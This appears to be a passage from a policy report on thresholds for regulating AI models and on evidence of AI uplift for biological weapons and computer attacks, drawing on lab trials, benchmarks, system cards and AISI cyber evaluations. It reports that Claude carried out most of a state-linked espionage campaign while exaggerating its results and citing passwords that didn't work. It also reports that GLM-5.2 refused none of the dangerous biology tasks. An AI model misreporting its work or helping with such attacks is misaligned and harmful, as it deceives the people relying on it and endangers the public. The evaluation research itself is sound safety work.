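Computing done after training also matters, such as the extra working time that improved o1's answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that it could make a model below a threshold as capable as those above it, although an older model may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times as much computing. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the regimes it reviewed attached any duty to computing at the point of use. Such a duty would be awkward to write, because the same model would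 fall inside or outside the rule depending on what each user did with it.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with a model's average error, error with ability, and ability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They reply to Hooker that a threshold need only be a first filter. It determines which models a company must report and test, and the test results then determine which safeguards it needs. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The EU's law partly works this way, since the provider of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

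Testing the models above a compute threshold is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold covers harmless ones, because tests can clear those. It does much less about dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody has to test them. In 2024 Heim and Koessler thought later improvements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling, and they expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. GLM-5 fits poorly with those expectations. Its developers found it comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two leading American models, on an average of eight benchmarks, yet its estimated training compute is below both the EU and US thresholds.

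Compute thresholds may still be useful for early warning, because cheaper models have tended to match the leading companies' models some months later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. A government that learned of a dangerous ability from a frontier developer would therefore have some time to prepare before cheaper models had it too, but the same threshold might not cover those models.

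A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year. According to Maldonado, Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, and that 165 would exceed the EU's threshold.

Whether to raise or lower the compute threshold depends on its purpose. Toner and Fist distinguish models that push beyond what AI could do before from models above a certain level of danger. The threshold should rise as the largest models grow if the rule is meant to discover new dangers, but fall as training becomes more efficient if the rule is meant to control a known one, so no single number can serve both purposes for long. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁵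 three years later.

### Measured capability

Capability thresholds are the most common type in companies' own safety frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Capability is more directly linked to the eventual harm than compute is, and easier to measure than risk. The June 2026 US executive order also uses a capability threshold, with a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities.

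Whether a rule covers a model can depend on which test regulators choose. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives results for GLM-5.2, a successor to GLM-5 that came out in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it only matched the older Opus 4.5. A rule for every model at least as capable as Opus 4.6 would therefore have covered GLM-5.2 if regulators had used the first test, but not the second. The institute also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, since it hadn't tried to get the best possible performance out of them.

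Testers also need a model that is at least partly trained, and by then a thief may already have copied the weights. A duty to protect weights during training therefore needs an earlier trigger, such as the amount of compute a developer plans to use.

As Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, a capability threshold also gives companies a reason not to look for worrying results. A regulator could remove much of that incentive by making the tests compulsory, but would then have to decide who must run them. Transformer argues that testing every new model would ruin many start-ups and waste effort on thousands of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. That is the best argument for keeping some cruder filter to decide which models must be tested, even if compute isn't the right one.

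Legislators must also choose whether to define the covered models by a fixed level of ability or by comparison with the best models. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on relevant capabilities and update it regularly, so that it covers only a few models. The EU already defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. A comparison keeps the group small, but a model can drop out when better ones appear, even though it can still help an attacker just as much.

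### The developer's size or spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative threshold of $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development would apply to companies instead of models. They expect it to need fewer updates than a technical threshold, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models.

A rule about companies would also spare regulators from deciding what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune their models, combine them and add software to them. If the rule applied to models, each change would raise the question of whether the company must report again. A rule about companies could instead have the developer report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in its systems, and sooner if it made a decision likely to add substantial risk. The rule could also cover a system of several hundred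 small models working together, none of which would pass a compute threshold alone.

A company might split its spending between subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat linked companies as one, and that splitting would be particularly obvious in an industry with so few leading developers.

The choice between revenue and AI spending as the measure also affects which companies a rule covers. Imagine a start-up that raises $3 billion from investors, spends half of it on AI research this year and earns $100 million in revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would cover it. The three US state laws would not treat it as a large developer, because its revenue is below their $500 million threshold, so it would have only the lighter duties even if it had trained a model above 10²⁶ operations. Revenue is a reasonable measure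 if the purpose is to avoid overburdening small businesses, but spending on AI is better for finding the companies most likely to create new dangers.

Bommasani and colleagues are wary of ordinary measures of company size. Head count, for example, could leave out an influential AI developer with a small staff and include a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI. Counting only AI spending avoids including the huge company, and the state laws avoid it by also requiring a model above 10²⁶ operations. But small, influential developers could still be left out under either approach. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek as a small company that built a hugely influential model.

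Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that if models well behind the frontier became able to help many people make biological weapons, rules for the largest developers would still be needed but wouldn't be enough. They admit they have no very good answer for the rest. They think strict limits on who may possess or use a capable model could seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they put more hope in strengthening society's defences.

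### Designation by an agency

An agency can also name the models it considers dangerous. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. It may consider the number of weights, the quality and size of the training data, energy use, test results and how many people or businesses use the model. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that falls outside the numerical criteria. The EU can therefore cover an efficient model such as GLM-5, while the US state laws have no equivalent way to do so.

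The act refers to capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those of the most advanced models but doesn't define "equivalent", so a developer below the threshold can't be sure in advance how the Commission will treat it. The AI Office also needs enough staff to find and assess models that nobody has reported to it, and critics already consider its resources inadequate. If a developer publishes a model's weights at release, even a quick designation comes too late to keep them from attackers.

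Some criteria suit certain dangers better than others. The number of users is a sensible guide to the damage a faulty or biased model could do, but it is almost no help in judging the risk from biological weapons, since a single user could cause a catastrophe.

### Which lines catch the biological danger?

General-purpose models and specialised biology tools need separate answers. A general-purpose model carries the risk if it gives a would-be attacker enough help to make a known pathogen, and the amount of help needed doesn't rise just because better models appear. Any other model with the same ability carries the same risk, however far behind the frontier it is. A fixed capability threshold therefore fits this risk best, provided that the tests are sound and someone is required to run them.

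Compute and developer thresholds would probably cover the first general model to reach that level, but they could easily miss its imitators. An evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the potentially dangerous biology tasks. It has the same number of weights as GLM-5, according to *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). To pass 10²⁶ operations with 40 billion weights in use, a developer would have to train on more than 400 trillion tokens, about 15 times as many as for GLM-5.

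Heim and Koessler doubt that a compute threshold makes sense for specialised biology tools. Researchers have little evidence on how these tools improve with scale, and data quality matters much more for them than for general models. The tools also need about a hundredth as much compute as general models, so a threshold low enough to include them could apply to many developers. As the hypothetical model with 7 billion weights shows, a small project can reach 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the state laws' threshold.

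A spending threshold would also miss most of these tools, since many come from university laboratories. Capability tests would be more relevant, but few developers of such tools run any. Designation is the most promising route, because an agency with biological expertise could look at what a tool does and whether its developers trained it on sensitive data. The agency would need a law that covers specialised tools, and most laws written for general-purpose models do not.

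### Which lines catch the cyber danger?

Hacking ability depends heavily on skill at coding and at carrying out long tasks, which general-purpose developers are already trying to improve. The companies with the largest budgets are therefore likely to produce the most capable models first, and both compute and spending thresholds would usually cover them. The software under attack also changes, unlike the biology of a known pathogen. Defenders can use a new model to find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar one, which makes older models somewhat less useful to attackers. A threshold that moves with the frontier therefore suits cyber risks better than biological ones, although organisations that are slow to install fixes will stay vulnerable to older models.

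The time defenders have depends on how quickly other developers catch up. AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed the closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ may well miss models like these.

Cheap models also make the amount of computing used to run a model more important. In AISI's simulated network attacks, a long run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. V4-Pro completed less of the main simulated attack, so repeated attempts might not make up the difference. But a test that allowed each model only one attempt could miss part of the danger. A capability threshold for cyber should therefore specify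 both the score that triggers the duty and how much money or computing the testers may spend.

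## How much do AI models help someone make a biological weapon?

General-purpose AI models clearly help people with little biological training answer hard biology questions on a computer, but it is much less certain that they help such people do the laboratory work. In the largest laboratory trial so far, which used models from mid-2025, AI made no clear difference to how many beginners completed a set of tasks modelled on making a virus. Models have improved a good deal since then, but most of the evidence on newer ones comes from written tests and plans.

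Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much a model improves a person's performance. They usually measure it by giving some people a model and the internet, giving others only the internet, and comparing the results. In the formula for added harm, such a study can help estimate only p₁ − p₀, the increase in an attempt's chance of success.

### The early studies

In 2023, researchers had three small groups of students with no scientific training use chatbots to plan a biological attack. They concluded that such models would give many people access to agents capable of causing a pandemic, but they had no comparison group that used only the internet. Two later studies included such a group. RAND, a US research organisation, recruited 45 people with varying expertise, and OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 undergraduates. Neither study found a statistically significant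 benefit from using a model.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed this work and concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk. It also criticized how researchers were studying the problem. Finding information is an early stage of an attack, and an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which some estimates suggest only about 30,000 people have. Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment linking better access to information with success at the later stages.

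A non-significant result in a small study is weak evidence that a model has no effect, and both studies tested models that newer ones have long since surpassed. The objection about later stages remains more convincing.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with physical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. A statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

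The participants worked alone, using low-risk materials, on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three "core" tasks. The task-by-task figures below come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

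| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with models and five without completed the core tasks. The P value was 0.759, so if models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the model group about 76% of the time.

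With only nine successes in total, the comparison is very imprecise. Two more successes in the model group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the internet group's. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the tasks proved far harder. They calculated that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

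Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. Under the model's assumptions, there was a 95% probability that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 86% probability that it was above 1. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

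Other results also suggested a modest benefit. People with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, such as a five-fold increase, for beginners using mid-2025 models in these conditions, but it can't distinguish a doubling from no effect.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one process, so the trial left out some of the hardest obstacles. But they had only eight weeks to work and four hours of training in using AI, and a determined attacker could take longer and learn to use the models better. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but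 had no authority over the design.

In a similar but much smaller earlier study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

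Chance alone could produce a difference that large. If four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, random assignment would put at least three of them in the o1 group about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. After a second attempt, four people in the o1 group had succeeded. The paper gives the other group's final total as three, although the successes it lists add up to two. Romero-Severson and colleagues presented the work as a pilot and said it was too small for statistically significant results. It can't establish or rule out an effect of o1, but it did show that such experiments are feasible.

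### Biology questions on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much bigger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in the same month as the large laboratory trial. They gave eight sets of difficult tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The tasks ranged from multiple-choice questions about virology to writing code, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with models and without them. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and programming experience, each worked either only with models or only without them.

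Zhang and colleagues reported that people with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. Even the bottom of the interval is far above 1, so this is strong evidence that models helped with these tasks.

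Beginners with models also beat experts without them on three of the four task sets where the two groups could be compared. On one set of virology questions, beginners scored 28% with models and 5% without, while experts scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't consult colleagues, so the comparison doesn't show that a beginner with a chatbot can replace an expert.

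The study has other weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had a model, which may have affected their effort, and a few found some of the questions posted online. Most importantly, all the tasks took place on a computer. But the result weakens one reassuring reading of the 2024 studies, that models offered little beyond what people could find on the internet. Nearly 90% of participants with models gave no indication that safeguards had hindered them.

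### Why did the laboratory results look so different?

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people find hard to put into words and usually learn by doing. A model can describe how healthy cells should look under a microscope, but a beginner still has to recognise them. Participants in the laboratory trial seem to have felt this difficulty. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the model users believed less strongly in the eighth week than in the second that AI was helping them. Heavier users of the models weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

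Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' chats and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models. They focused on the stage of the DNA task in which people choose the right pieces to join, which is done entirely on a computer.

In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with models had requested the right materials, but only 12 of those 56 completed the task. This 21% success rate made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Among those 29, the success rate for the hands-on work was 41%. The reanalysis also found that the models had often given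 incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. The older models had also given much worse answers to poorly written questions than the 2026 models did.

If better advice had raised the completion rate to 41% for all 60 people who requested any materials, about 25 of the 77, or 32%, would have completed the DNA task, compared with 18% of the internet group. That would have been a substantial benefit, but the 41% figure is probably too high for the whole group, since people who got the computer work right may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

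The effect on the main outcome is harder to predict. Only 18% of the model group produced a virus, and they received ready-made DNA for that task. Better advice on assembling DNA therefore couldn't, by itself, have raised the share completing all three core tasks above 18%. That ceiling is more than three times the 5.2% who completed them, so wrong advice could have hidden a large effect. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that trials with newer models could show more uplift, but they haven't shown that beginners would do better with those models.

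Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), who work with Rodriguez and colleagues, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people exaggerate this barrier. They think beginners can learn basic laboratory skills in days or weeks, while the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years to develop. They point out that about 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, take part in an international biological engineering competition each year. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but argue that the simplest forms of misuse wouldn't require it.

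The laboratory trial partly supports them. More than half of the participants without AI learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge. But only 12% of that group produced a virus, even with all the equipment and materials at hand. Many students in competitions also have teachers and teammates, whereas the trial's participants had nobody to ask.

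Both explanations are probably right about different parts of the work. Bad advice seems to have held people back when they chose pieces of DNA, while inexperience probably mattered more in the hands-on lab work. If bad advice was the bigger problem, the trial's reassuring result will quickly become outdated, because developers can correct a model's mistakes faster than a beginner can gain years of experience.

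For one long virology task in Zhang and colleagues' study, participants received the scientific paper that described the underlying method. The group with models scored 53% and the group without them scored 58%, which isn't a meaningful difference. The models may therefore have helped mainly by finding the right information, although the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task. Models working alone often did better than beginners using them, so the beginners weren't getting all the available help.

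### Do trained people gain more than beginners?

A beginner may not know what to ask a model, or may not notice when its answer is wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may therefore gain more from a model than beginners. It also suggests that experts in one field could use models to work in a neighbouring one.

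The best public evidence on trained people comes from system cards, the documents developers publish to describe a model and its tests. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card in April 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise 16 hours to write a complete protocol for making a virus that was difficult to make and already described in publications. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

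| Group | Number of people | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |

The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. This is reasonably good evidence that the model improved written plans, but the groups were small, and people using Opus 4.6 did worse than those who used the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours, while the other two had three, which may explain some of that difference.

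Nobody in the trial wrote a protocol that would have worked. The best one had two critical failures, either of which would have stopped it. Reducing the number of failures from 6.6 to 4.3 might therefore not make a first attempt any more likely to succeed, although it would leave less work for someone who could find and correct the remaining errors. Someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic describes as difficult even for experts.

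In a second trial, ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Independent experts judged that no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. More than a dozen specialists also tested the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Unlike most of the other studies, this exercise compared the model with the tools available in 2023. This keeps the baseline fixed as new models appear, but the ratings include help that people could already have got from other recent models.

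Several of those specialists thought the model helped most where the user knew least, which seems to support the view that beginners gain more. But one warned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field. The model also tended to elaborate on flawed ideas instead of challenging them, which would be a bigger problem for a beginner than for someone with enough training to see the flaw.

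How much a model adds to the risk depends on who uses it as well as on the size of the gain, because trained people start closer to success. In an invented example, twenty beginners each attempt an attack every year with a 0.01% chance of success, and one trained biologist makes one attempt a year with a 5% chance. If a model doubled everyone's chances, the beginners would add 0.002 expected successes a year and the biologist would add 0.05, or 25 times as many.

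Many people also have biological training. US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, a figure Jia and colleagues cite. That rate would produce about 1.3 million graduates in a decade. If models gave 2% of them the abilities that only 30,000 people are thought to have today, the number of capable people would almost double. Almost none of these graduates would want to hurt anyone, but that is also true of the 30,000 people who already have the abilities.

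Beginners would be a greater concern if a model could guide them through every stage, since far more people could then attempt an attack. The laboratory trial suggests that models were far from able to do this in mid-2025. For now, the more worrying group is probably people with some relevant training who lack one or two crucial skills. Both of the laboratory studies described above recruited beginners, so they can't show how much models help people with partial training. In a commentary on the Active Site trial for METR, an AI evaluation organisation, one of the trial's authors called for pilot studies of experts to start now, and acknowledged that studies of experts will be substantially harder to run.

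### What can the latest models do?

Models released in late 2026 know a great deal of relevant biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives results for an OpenAI model released on 17 November. With its safeguards reduced, the model scored about 61% on the difficult virology questions it didn't refuse, compared with about 22% for experts. Its score was only about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra's. It did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on a test about human pathogens, but worse on two other tests. SecureBio found no distinct jump in its biological abilities.

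Developers' assessments are more cautious than they were a year or two ago. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic judged that the model could help with known weapons but hadn't reached its higher threshold, for new ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

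*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of a later assessment, notes that Anthropic already treats several models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make, obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that Anthropic run more tests with human participants and arrange independent risk assessments, which would help offset the company's incentive to estimate the risk as low.

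OpenAI rates a model "High" when its abilities call for extra safeguards, and "Critical" when they reach a more dangerous level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* says the company treated both models it released that month as High in biology and chemistry. *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, OpenAI's system card for a model with additional training in biology, reports that the model met the threshold for High but not for Critical in the company's tests.

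These ratings partly reflect how careful a company chooses to be. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card explains that the company gave an earlier product a High rating without definitive evidence that it deserved one. A company can reasonably add safeguards before it is sure they are necessary, but a regulator shouldn't treat the resulting label as a measurement of uplift.

High scores on biology benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are also hard to interpret. When models scored below experts, companies could use the results to argue that a model was unlikely to be dangerous. That argument no longer works for a model that outscores experts, but its score doesn't show that anyone can use it to make a weapon. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that two of three benchmarks it discussed were largely saturated, meaning the best models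 already scored close to the maximum and the tests could no longer tell them apart.

The remaining questions may still be useful. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), used a statistical method to estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. It found that many questions were no longer informative, but that models' recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real risks.

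In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, raises the broader problem that these tests are far from estimating real-world risk. Peppin and colleagues' 2024 objection also still applies to most benchmarks, because a model can answer a question about laboratory work without anyone having to do it. They wanted researchers to study the whole chain from an attacker's intention to the release of a pathogen, and to give more attention to specialised biological tools.

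Models also have weaknesses that question-and-answer tests can miss. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute saw models do better on biology questions but still struggle to complete a DNA design task from start to finish. The article also covers an October warning from the head of MI5, Britain's security service, that AI could change the threat from biological weapons.

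### From ability to harm

None of these studies or assessments documents a biological attack carried out with help from an AI model. The most concrete reports of worrying use came in September 2026, when Anthropic announced it had blocked scientists using its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) counted five cases, all involving scientists.

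These cases fit the idea that trained people deserve more attention than beginners. But there are only five, and Anthropic may have missed others. Research that could support a weapons programme may also have a legitimate purpose, so the reports don't establish that anyone intended to make a weapon, or that a model brought them closer to having one. The absence of a known attack is also weak evidence, since such attacks are rare anyway.

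*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the results of the Active Site trial with forecasts collected before the results came out. The forecasts came from 30 people with excellent forecasting records ("superforecasters"), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of beginners would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, but the groups were too small to be confident that virologists are worse forecasters.

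The same people estimated the chance that a disease outbreak caused by humans, whether by accident or in an attack, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of them put it at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

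Parry and colleagues then asked them to imagine a new trial in which 25% of beginners with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, a little more than double, although the laboratory success rate was five times higher with models. The smaller increase in risk is plausible because an attacker would still face other obstacles, and some outbreaks would begin with accidents or with people who didn't need a model.

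But that increase would still be serious. A rise of 0.4 percentage points in the yearly chance of an outbreak that killed 100,000 people would mean 400 more expected deaths a year. An outbreak could kill far more than the minimum in the definition, so the expected harm might be much higher. However, these forecasts are opinions about a hypothetical result, from people who had mostly overestimated how much the 2025 models would help. They also don't isolate the effect of AI, because a forecaster who imagines much more capable models may also imagine other changes in the world.

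As of December 2026, there is strong evidence that models provide useful biological knowledge and some evidence that they help trained people write better plans. Researchers have not shown that models help anyone complete the practical work of making a weapon, and have studied that work much less. The mid-2025 trial narrowed the range of plausible effects for beginners, but it can't rule out a large effect from models released a year or more later.

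Repeating the trial with newer models would be the most direct way to find out. The first trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR's commentary, which is less than the $2.9 million estimated for one well-known biology benchmark. Time is a bigger problem than money, because preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was under way. The commentary therefore proposes a new trial every six months. After learning the 2025 results, forecasters expected 7% of beginners with models to complete the core tasks if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

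## How much do AI models help attackers break into computers?

The best AI models of late 2026 can find unknown flaws in widely used software and build working attacks on them with little or no human help. It is much less clear how much damage attackers have done with these abilities. Public reports rarely separate what AI contributed from what attackers could have done anyway, and software makers are using the same models to fix their code.

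### How cyber risk differs from biological risk

A model connected to the right tools can often carry out a computer attack itself, whereas its advice about a virus does no harm until somebody carries it out in a laboratory. The main cyber evaluations therefore test models working alone instead of comparing people with and without a model. These tests are good evidence of what a model can do, but they don't directly measure how much it helps an attacker, and a skilled hacker may gain much less than a beginner.

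Attacks are also frequent. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year but says the figure is hard to estimate. A 1% rise would cost $5 billion, but nobody could detect it in such a rough total. Regulators can learn from experience only if victims report attacks in enough detail to show what AI did.

Defenders can use the same models on their own code. Once a software company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the update, or patch, attacks that depend on that flaw stop working. A vaccine can protect people from a known virus in a similar way, but developing one and vaccinating a population usually takes much longer. However, attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was, which puts anyone slow to install it in more danger.

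### The evidence up to 2025

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that automated flaw-finding added little risk. They assumed that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Their judgement fitted the models of the time, the best of which could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026.

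By late 2025 a model could do most of the work in a real attack. That November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a group that had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its output.

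If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team can run five to ten times as many attacks. Even a model no better than a human hacker could increase harm by making more attempts possible. But a state-backed group has plenty of other means, and Anthropic's report doesn't show that the break-ins would have failed without AI.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it withheld from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing it gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage to find and fix flaws. About 150 more organisations were due to join in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*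 (2026).

AISI tested Mythos Preview in two ways. In the shorter tasks, a model has to break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The longer test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, ending with a complete takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

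AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did even better. It took over the network in six of ten attempts. In three of ten, it completed a second simulation, involving industrial equipment, that the earlier version had failed to complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. If the two Mythos versions were equally good, the newer one would still have at least six of their nine successes on the first simulation about 18% of the time by chance.

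These networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, the length was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing almost sixfold each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by so much that the test could no longer measure them properly. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed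 all six every time.

Anthropic's own tests found the biggest improvement in writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to do something the computer's owner hasn't allowed. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Opus 4.6 turned flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser into a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test covered one component of the browser, and many of the exploits may have used the same flaws, so the result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview found 181 ways to take over somebody's computer.

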